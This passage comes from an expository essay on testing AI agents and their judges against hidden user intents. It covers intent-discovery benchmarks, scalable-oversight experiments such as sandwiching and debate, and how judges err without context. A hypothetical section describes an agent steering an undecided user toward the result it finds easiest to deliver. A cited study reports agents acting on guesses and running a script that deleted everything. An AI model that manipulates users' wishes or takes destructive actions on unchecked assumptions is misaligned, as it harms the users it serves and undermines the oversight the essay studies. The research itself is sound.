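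- **Near misses.** Each related option that doesn't match the intent adds 0.25 to a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1, the intent moves up one state and the threshold resets. Otherwise the program subtracts the score from the threshold, so later near misses have a better chance of succeeding.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user wants a poem with an animal in it. Below "animal" in the tree is "pet", and below "pet" is "cat". The table applies their rules to an invented conversation in which the threshold for "cat" is 0.6:

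| What the agent does | "Pet" | "Cat" | What the user might reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what kind of animal | Undiscovered | Undiscovered | "I'm not sure" |
| Writes a poem about a dog | Discovered | Undiscovered, threshold now 0.35 | "A pet is good, but this isn't quite right" |
| Asks what type of pet | Discovered | Undiscovered | "I don't know, maybe a different one" |
| Offers versions with a rabbit and a parrot | Discovered | Emerging, because 0.5 exceeds 0.35 | "Something furry that keeps to itself?" |
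| Offers a version with a cat | Discovered | Discovered | "Yes, a cat" |

The dog satisfies "pet" but is only a near miss for "cat". Asking "what type of pet?" fails because the rules don't yet let the user come up with "cat" without help. "Would you like a cat?" would have worked at the same point because it names the option. A simulated user with an ordinary planted intent would have answered "a cat" to the first question.

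### Results with DiscoverLLM

Kim and colleagues used this simulated user to train small versions of Llama and Qwen. Each reply earns one point per newly discovered intent, minus a length penalty of at most one point. A reply that uncovers two intents therefore earns at least one point, however long it is.

The discovery score is the share of intents that the user has discovered after five turns, leaving out those that every tested model uncovered and those that none did. The table compares the best untrained or previously trained model with the best version of DiscoverLLM for each task:

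| Task | Llama, best baseline | Llama, DiscoverLLM | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The gains reach almost seven points, but there was no gain for one combination. Kim and colleagues picked the best of three or four trained versions for each task after seeing the results, so the gains look somewhat larger than a single version would achieve.

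CollabLLM, the Llama model that Wu and colleagues trained to work with users, scored below the original Llama in all three tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM's tendency to ask clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer. Training with one kind of user can therefore teach an agent behavior that doesn't work with another.

DiscoverLLM's lead did not depend much on which model played the user. It was 3.5 points with the original Gemini model, 4.4 with a GPT model and 2.8 with a Claude model. But all three simulated users followed the same rules about trees and near misses, so this is weak evidence of how DiscoverLLM would do with people who form preferences differently.

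The more relevant test is a study in which 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. They chose a topic from a list but had no goal card. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen model and 72% for Qwen with a prompt to help users explore. If the three groups were of equal size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the lead over the original model is one person. Average ratings and time spent also favored DiscoverLLM, but the study is too small for a strong conclusion. Some participants praised DiscoverLLM for anticipating their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or standardized.

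Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user models the discovery of preferences but not their construction. The agent can bring out only preferences that are already in the tree. The simulated user also never changes its mind about an intent once it has discovered it.

To check how much the second simplification matters, the researchers looked for reversals in the 75 conversations and found them in four. One participant went from fantasy to something "grounded in reality", and another from free verse to rhyme. The researchers checked by hand only the possible reversals that a language model had flagged, so they may have missed some. The participants were writing short texts for a study that took about 15 minutes, and people may change their minds more often over a long project. The check also can't show whether the preferences existed before the conversation or came from the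 assistant's suggestions.

### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

Seeing options is not always enough. Someone buying hiking boots may have no preference about lug depth, the depth of the tread, because they don't know that it affects which terrain they can walk on safely. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use a distinction from economics to sort product features by what a user needs in order to form a preference:

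- For a "search" feature, such as price, a question is enough.
- For an "experience" feature, the user needs to see examples.
- For a "credence" feature, such as lug depth for a beginner, the user needs an explanation.

The simulated user has a preference state, which is the set of features it currently has preferences about. The set starts small and grows when the agent mentions a feature in a suitable way. For example, the agent adds lug depth to the set by explaining it, but not by only asking about it.

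Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

This is good evidence that a question alone often isn't enough. But the researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study can't separate people who discovered what they liked from people who made up an answer.

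The benchmark, CoShop, uses 300 simulated users based on real people's purchases or ratings of clothes, films and books. An agent talks with a user for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user then picks one according to its preference state. The agent and user succeed only if that item is the one the real person bought or rated highly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% with these users. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question could reveal any preference, and 27.7% when some preferences could be revealed only through examples or explanations. Its success rate ranged from 56% for clothes to 6% for books. None of the five models explained technical features, although their instructions summarized the theory. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with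 complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

The benchmark sorts features by purchase history, which sometimes gives odd results. A feature counts as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalog or if the user chose it less often than its frequency there would suggest. For books, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 users, so none of them can ask for a favorite author until the agent has explained something about authors. The model that interprets the agents' messages correctly identified the feature in a question only 74% of the time, so some useful questions may have had no effect.

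### Changes of mind constructed backwards

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, test whether agents can keep up when users change their requests. They begin with an existing task that has a verified answer and make it the last request in a conversation. They then invent a history that leads up to it. Applied to the customer list, the method works like this:

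1. The final request is for last quarter's top customers by revenue, without resellers. The correct list is already known.
2. A language model invents an earlier value for one of the details, such as ranking by number of orders.
3. It also invents an earlier task that shares some details, such as counting last quarter's new customers.
4. A program spreads these over several turns, so that each replaced value comes before the correct one and the last turn completes the original request.

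The manager first asks for the number of new customers, then for the top customers by number of orders. A turn later the manager asks to rank them by revenue instead, and finally remembers to exclude resellers. Tack and colleagues call the first change a switch (a new task), the second a revision (a new value for a detail) and the third a reveal (a detail the user hadn't mentioned).

The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates in percent. The last column combines two changes of each kind:

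| Task | Complete request | Two revisions | Two switches | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Search | 65 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Programming | 86 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Revised details had little effect on performance. Switching tasks hurt performance more in mathematics and database queries, perhaps because the agent had to decide which details from the old task still applied. With only 50 programming tasks and 100 each for search and database queries, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

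Much of the drop in performance seems to come from models losing track of the request. On the database queries with two switches, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65% to 75% when every turn included a summary of what the user currently wanted, which made up two-thirds of the drop.

Some of the largest drops in score may reflect a limit on tool calls more than an inability to follow a changing request. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero on the programming tasks with six changes. Tack and colleagues attribute such collapses to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 a limit of 200 because these two models reached 100 more readily, and with the higher limit, DeepSeek's score didn't fall at all.

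The experimenters in this design started from the manager's final wish and added the apparent changes of mind afterwards. By default, the manager's messages follow a script regardless of the agent's replies. Because the experimenters know the final wish in advance, as with MultiWOZ's fallback options, they can easily check the last answer. The benchmark doesn't score earlier turns, so an agent that gave the wrong number of new customers would still pass if its final list was right.

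### The Vague Requester and the Mind Changer

Brehme and colleagues' simulated users do respond to the agent's work. Their framework turns existing programming tasks into conversations and gives the simulated user the full task, the reference solution and the agent's latest code changes. Besides the Expert Nitpicker, the user can play a Vague Requester, who gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent, or a Mind Changer, who is supposed to reverse the overall goal partway through.

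In one task, the agent had to fix a calculation in the astronomy library Astropy. The Mind Changer first asked for one method of handling nested models, then told the agent to "completely pivot" to another, but the goal stayed the same. The framework makes a real reversal difficult because a second model rejects any message that strays from the original task, and the original tests still decide whether the agent succeeds.

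The Vague Requester caused more trouble on this task. The agent began with a one-line change that appears to match the reference solution. The simulated user then asked whether the change covered every combination of models, and the agent rewrote much of the code, breaking ten previously passing tests. The agent should have checked its work, but the user had also steered it away from what was probably a correct fix.

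A pilot with 11 tasks gives little basis for comparing the roles. The agent solved four with the Nitpicker, four with the Mind Changer, three with the Vague Requester and three when it received the full task in a single message.

### When the agent shapes the wish

In all four designs, the user's requests develop during the conversation, but the answer key doesn't:

| Design | What changes during the conversation | Answer key |
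|---|---|---|
| DiscoverLLM | Which intents the user can state | The intents in the tree, taken from a finished work |
| CoShop | Which features the user has a preference about | The item that a real person bought or rated highly |
| Tack and colleagues' conversations | The task and its details, according to a script | The answer or tests for the last request |
| SWE-DIVE | The user's instructions | The original task's tests |

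The same is true of Dai and colleagues' design with an intent evolver. A fixed key lets researchers compare agents, but it assumes that every agent should lead the user to the same final intent. If a real manager comes to prefer a ranking by profit because the agent explained why revenue was misleading, the agent has helped, but it would fail under a key that requires a ranking by revenue.

Changing the answer key to match the user's final wish would create another problem, because the agent could influence that wish. An agent that is better at counting orders than at calculating revenue could persuade an undecided manager that the number of orders is what matters, then deliver that number. Training that rewarded agents for satisfying the final wish could encourage this, even if nobody intended it.

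A fixed key doesn't reward this kind of persuasion, but it also can't show whether an agent influences people. Suppose 100 undecided managers use an agent that suggests revenue first, and another 100 use one that suggests orders first. If 80% of managers accept the first suggestion and the rest choose the alternative, 80 managers in the first group will want revenue, but only 20 in the second. If both agents deliver what the managers ask for, both score 100% with a key that follows each manager's final wish.

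If we replace these people with simulated managers, half with a hidden preference for revenue and half for orders, both agents again score 100%, because each manager rejects a suggestion that doesn't match its preference and accepts the other. Neither score shows that the choice of agent changed what 60 of the 100 real managers wanted.

Kim and colleagues recognize that an agent has more influence when users start without any direction. Their participants' comments illustrate how hard this influence is to detect. Someone who felt that DiscoverLLM anticipated their thoughts may have discovered a preference they already had, or may have adopted the assistant's suggestion and believed it had been their own.

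An experiment could measure the influence by randomly assigning people to agents that suggest different options, then comparing what they want at the end. If the groups' final wishes differ by more than chance would explain, the agents helped to create them. To test whether the influence was good for the users, researchers could show both groups both versions of the work and ask them again what they want after they have used one for a while.

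## Testing judges of agent work against planted intents

Besides scoring agents, experimenters can use the planted intent to test the people or models who judge an agent's work. Suppose a colleague or a language model checks the customer list before it goes to the sales manager, without knowing that the manager wanted resellers left out. The experimenter knows this, so they can count how often the judge approves a list that includes resellers.

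### Sandwiching

The idea comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Testing whether such supervision works requires someone who can tell whether the system's answers are right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, laypeople might try to get good medical advice from a model that knows more medicine than they do. Doctors would check the advice at the end but otherwise stay out of the process. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

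Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions required specialist knowledge, and others concerned long texts that participants had too little time to read. The tests had answer keys, which took the place of the experts. Participants using the model got more answers right than either they or the model did alone. The model is long out of date, so the study matters now mainly because it showed that such experiments are practical.

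Later experiments often gave the judge less information rather than less expertise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a text the judges couldn't read, while two models that could read it argued for opposing answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), found that debate helped judges who lacked such a text, but had mixed results when the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters.

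Like Khan and colleagues' judges, who lacked a text, a judge who hasn't seen the planted intent lacks information that the experimenter has, in this case the user's goal. As in a sandwiching experiment, an agent that has questioned the simulated user knows more than a judge who sees only the request, but less than the experimenter.

An agent that asked no questions knows no more about what the manager wants than the judge does. If both assume that "top" means the most orders, the judge will approve the wrong list. Adding more judges may not help, because they could all make the same assumption, and their agreement would look like evidence that the list is right.

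### Judging the same work three times

To measure what the missing intent costs, an experimenter can have the same work judged under three conditions:

1. Collect finished work from several agents, including some that asked questions and some that guessed.
2. Use the answer key to label each piece as meeting or missing the planted intent. The key needs the checks described earlier, since a faulty key would make a good judge look bad. A simulated user's approval is no substitute, because simulated users tend to rate conversations generously.
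3. Have the judge approve or reject each piece after seeing only the request, the work and any files the agent could use.
4. Repeat this with the dialogue between the agent and the simulated user added.
5. Repeat it again with the full planted intent.

The judge's other instructions should stay the same across conditions. A language model judge needs a new session for each verdict so that it can't draw on what it saw earlier. Human judges can't forget an intent they have read, so each condition needs different people. The agent's closing message can also spoil the request-only condition by revealing part of the dialogue, as in "ranked by revenue, as you asked".

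The figures in this example are invented. Of 100 deliverables, 40 meet the planted intent and 60 don't:

| What the judge sees | Approved, of the 40 that meet the intent | Approved, of the 60 that miss it | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 36 | 34 | 62% |
| Request and dialogue | 36 | 16 | 80% |
| Full planted intent | 37 | 7 | 90% |

Given only the request, the judge correctly approves 36 deliverables and correctly rejects 26. Given the full intent, it correctly approves 37 and correctly rejects 53. Not knowing the intent therefore lowers its accuracy by 28 percentage points, from 90% to 62%. The remaining 10% of verdicts are wrong even with the full intent, so those errors have another cause, such as overlooking a wrong total.

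The dialogue recovers 18 of the 28 points. The other 10 could come from details the agent never asked about or from answers the judge overlooked. Comparing the dialogue with the planted intent would show which.

Accuracy alone makes the request-only judge look better than it is. Only 40% of the work meets the intent, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 60% of the time. The request-only judge approves 70% of the work, so a company that relied on it would greatly overestimate how often its agents succeed.

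Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer wrong approvals, which fall from 34 to 7. We would expect this, because a vague request allows more results than the intent behind it. But missing information can also make a judge too strict. If the company's biggest customer is a reseller, a correct list leaves it out, and a judge who doesn't know why may reject the list as incomplete.

With 100 deliverables, the 28-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points if few verdicts change for the worse. Work by different agents on the same task isn't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

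### Judges that already have the answers

Benchmark builders often check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In *iPrefBench*, the benchmark of phone tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 judges each session against a list of criteria. These cover both the action, such as whether the agent made a restaurant reservation, and the user's wishes, such as the restaurant, the time and the number of guests.

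Human annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 100 sessions. They agreed with the judge on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa = 0.89) and on whether the whole task succeeded in 97.0% of cases (kappa = 0.94). Only one person annotated each session, so the check doesn't measure how often people agree with each other. A second model judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the first on 95.9% of the criteria.

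These are good results for a judge that applies known criteria, but this judge has the user's profile, the hidden details of the request and the criteria. It is instructed to rely on these and "not your own assumptions". In the task about last night's show tickets, it only has to check whether the agent sent $85 to Theo Nguyen. A judge with just the request would have to decide whether the agent had sent the right amount to the right friend, and two such judges could agree on nearly every payment while both being wrong.

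The benchmark's results suggest that this would happen often. *iPrefBench* reports that Claude Opus 5, the best agent tested, met an average of 91.6% of the action criteria per task but fully succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks. In one case, the user asked an agent to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", and the agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in. A judge who saw only the request would see a completed booking and have little reason to object.

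A researcher could turn these sessions into the three-condition test by removing the profile, the hidden details and the criteria about the user's wishes from the judge's prompt. How much the dialogue would then help depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 normally obtained only 25.7% of the details available only from the user, so most of its dialogues would help a judge little. It obtained 85.0% when it had to consider what was unclear before starting.

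*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also validated a judge that uses a rubric. Its agents use software tools to complete tasks involving photos, documents and screenshots. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reads the full conversation and every tool call with its result, then applies five criteria, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused any unwanted changes. A session passes only if it meets all five.

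Three experts labelled 100 sessions, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86% (kappa = 0.709). The experts passed 44 sessions. The judge passed 34, including only two that the experts rejected, but it rejected 12 that the experts passed. Ma and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as a lower bound. They chose this judge from three candidates partly because it agreed best with human experts, so its agreement on new sessions could be slightly lower.

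This judge was too strict, whereas the request-only judge in the invented example was too lenient. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient with a rubric and the full conversation is therefore a poor guide to how it will err without them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also report high agreement between their judge and human annotators in the simulated iPhone scenarios, but there too the annotators used the judge's rubric.

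### Experiments that withhold information from the judge

Very few experiments have withheld a planted intent from a judge of agent work, and none appears to have compared all three conditions. The ColBench experiment described earlier comes close. Its critic trained agents much better when it could see the hidden target, but the experiment measured the trained agent's success, not the accuracy of the critic's verdicts. The other evidence comes mainly from judging written answers.

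The most similar experiment is by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took 1,881 vague questions that people had put to chatbots, such as "Is coffee good for you?". Language models wrote follow-up questions for each one, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, and chose an answer to each. Judges then compared two chatbots' replies, either with or without this context. The table shows how often judges agreed with the majority when the replies were the same in both conditions:

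| Chatbots compared | People, without context | People, with context | Models, without context | Models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The increases for model judges were statistically significant, but those for people were not. Judging the same replies, the models preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 53.0% to 39.1% without the context, but preferred GPT-4o by 53.7% to 46.0% with it. People preferred Gemini in both conditions. Judges with context also cited style, length or tone less often, perhaps because they had something more relevant to judge.

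This is good evidence that model judges give different verdicts when they are told what the user needs. It doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because there was no answer key and the judges could have agreed on the wrong reply. People who received the context also had to check each reply against every follow-up answer before choosing, and this checklist may itself have made their verdicts more consistent.

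*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how accurately judges assessed a text with and without the material it was supposed to be consistent with, such as a source document. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources didn't give a figure. The judge found no fault with this cautious answer until it saw the sources, one of which gave a price per square foot.

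Kumar and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it accepts. Random guessing would score 50%. On a collection of claims with known labels, three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it, so a more capable model did not make up for the missing information. By the same measure, the judge in the invented example improves from 67% to 90%.

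A judge that lacks information can also make the work worse if the system acts on its feedback. In a test of following instructions, a model's first drafts met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using reports from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise with no feedback raised the figure to 87%, and giving it a correct list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. In an exploratory test closer to the request-only condition, feedback from judges that saw the user's request but not the constraints was nearly as harmful. Similarly, a judge that assumes a customer list should include resellers might tell the agent to put them back.

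Kumar and colleagues did not study agents or hidden preferences. Their measurements are more useful here than their theory, because most of the numerical predictions they made from the theory failed.

### Details a judge could have inferred

A judge that sees only the request may also miss requirements that the request implies. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 pairs of answers. Judges were 27 points less accurate when they wrote their own criteria from the instruction than when they used criteria that experts had written from the same instruction.

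Nothing was hidden in this test; an expert might infer, for example, that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found only moderate correlations, from 0.33 to 0.55, between scores based on criteria written by models and scores based on criteria written by people.

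Part of the 28-point loss in the invented example could therefore come from poor inference rather than missing information. To separate the two, an experimenter could add a condition in which the judge receives criteria that a person wrote from the request alone. If accuracy rises from 62% to 70%, eight of the 28 points came from requirements that the judge missed but a careful reader could have inferred.

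It would also help to record the judge's assumptions before it sees the work. In a baseline method from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge writes four to seven separately checkable criteria from the prompt. If one is "Does the list include every type of customer?", the experimenter knows why the judge approved a list that includes resellers.

Some judges can look for missing information themselves. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that score a fixed set of material with judges that can run checks before reaching a verdict. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that giving judges tools and access to the agent's environment raised their F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. However, they removed database and file tasks with ambiguous descriptions and office tasks with subjective elements, so their results show that tools help judges check facts, but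 not that judges can work out what a user meant.

Tools would help a judge of the customer list if the manager's earlier reports all left out resellers. If only the manager knows that resellers should be left out, the judge would have to ask. A further condition could let the judge question the simulated user before giving a verdict, much as the participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could question the model.

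### Work that fits the request but not the intent

The main objection to this kind of test is that it may count a reasonable verdict as an error. A judge who has seen only the request might approve a ranking by number of orders. If the planted intent was a different ranking, that verdict is wrong, but it's hard to say what the judge should have done differently.

Suppose 20 of the 34 wrongly approved deliverables follow a reasonable reading of the request, while the other 14 contain mistakes under any reading, such as counting cancelled invoices. Suppose also that the 26 rejected deliverables that missed the intent are wrong under any reading. If we count every reasonable reading as acceptable, the judge made 82 correct decisions instead of 62. Its remaining errors are the 14 faulty deliverables it approved and the four good ones it rejected.

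The judge's verdict matched what the manager wanted 62% of the time, which matters to a company that relies on the judge. For someone choosing or training a judge, it matters more that 82% of the verdicts were reasonable given what the judge knew. A model trained to match the planted intent from the request alone may just learn which readings the experimenter usually plants.

One reply to the objection is to accept several readings. This stops a scorer from rejecting valid alternatives, as in Pei and colleagues' work on database queries. An experimenter could find the reasonable readings by asking several people what the request might mean before they see the planted intent. But accepting more readings makes the missing intent seem less harmful.

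*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses requests to a map service and allows more than one correct answer to each. For example, someone who has just arrived at a railway station might ask how to get to a hospital. Directions for driving and for public transport both answer the question, but a traveler without a car can use only the second. The benchmark separates the needs a request states from those it leaves unsaid, and divides the unstated needs into hard constraints and softer preferences with different weights. The answer key for the customer list could similarly treat leaving out resellers as essential and the file type as a mild preference.

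Several different results can satisfy one planted intent, so the judge should receive a written description of the intent, not a finished example. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, judges were more precise when they could see the original article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A judge given the experimenter's spreadsheet as a reference might similarly reject a correct list because its columns are in a different order.

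Another reply is to ask the judge for a separate verdict on whether the agent should have asked a question. For the three agents from the first section, the verdicts would be:

| Agent | Fits the request | Handled the ambiguity properly | Meets the planted intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted orders without asking | Yes | No | No |
| Guessed the right list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asked, then made the right list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

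A judge can reach the first verdict from the request and the work. The second also requires the dialogue, and only the third requires the planted intent. The judge can therefore approve the ranking by orders as a fair reading and still fault the agent for not checking.

Some benchmarks already assess this separately. The answer key in MapSatisfyBench includes whether the agent should ask questions and roughly how many would be useful. In iPrefBench, a second judge compares the agent's questions with a list of details the agent could learn only from the user. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents act on unjustified assumptions, without planting a full intent. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran the one that deleted everything.

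Their judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time on 48 sessions. But its prompt explains what to look for in each task, so the judge doesn't have to find the problem itself. The people who decide whether a question was needed could similarly be biased by hindsight, so they should not see the planted intent before deciding.

The judge should also be free to answer "I can't tell", because a forced choice rewards a judge that happens to share the experimenter's assumptions. If the judge sees only the request, its best verdict on the ranking by orders may be that the list is acceptable if the manager meant orders. An experimenter could ask the judge to list such open questions, then compare them with the hidden details. This would reward the judge for recognizing the limits of its information.

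### Standards that nobody can write down

Planted intents also have to be simple enough to write down. The manager's wishes for the customer list fit into one sentence, and a judge who reads it can check most of them in a few minutes. In the hardest oversight cases, the judge may lack both information about what the user wants and the skill to evaluate the work. A client can ask for a security review that finds every serious weakness in a computer system, but the client and an ordinary judge may both be unable to tell whether it did.

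Kenton and colleagues' mixed results suggest that a method that helps judges who lack information may not help judges who lack ability. A judge that does well when given the planted intent could therefore still fail on the security review. A judge that makes many errors even when given a simple intent is more concerning, since its verdicts are unlikely to improve on harder work.

Experimenters can make the judge's task harder without making the intent longer. A bug may take one sentence to describe, while checking the repair takes hours and a good knowledge of the program. If hidden tests can establish whether the repair works, the full-intent condition would measure how well the judge evaluates difficult work. Essays and business strategies may have no comparable test.

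People's actions can also reveal standards they never state. Bai and colleagues reconstruct users' needs partly from what the users did after making a request, but the answer key includes only needs that an agent could have inferred from information available before it replied.
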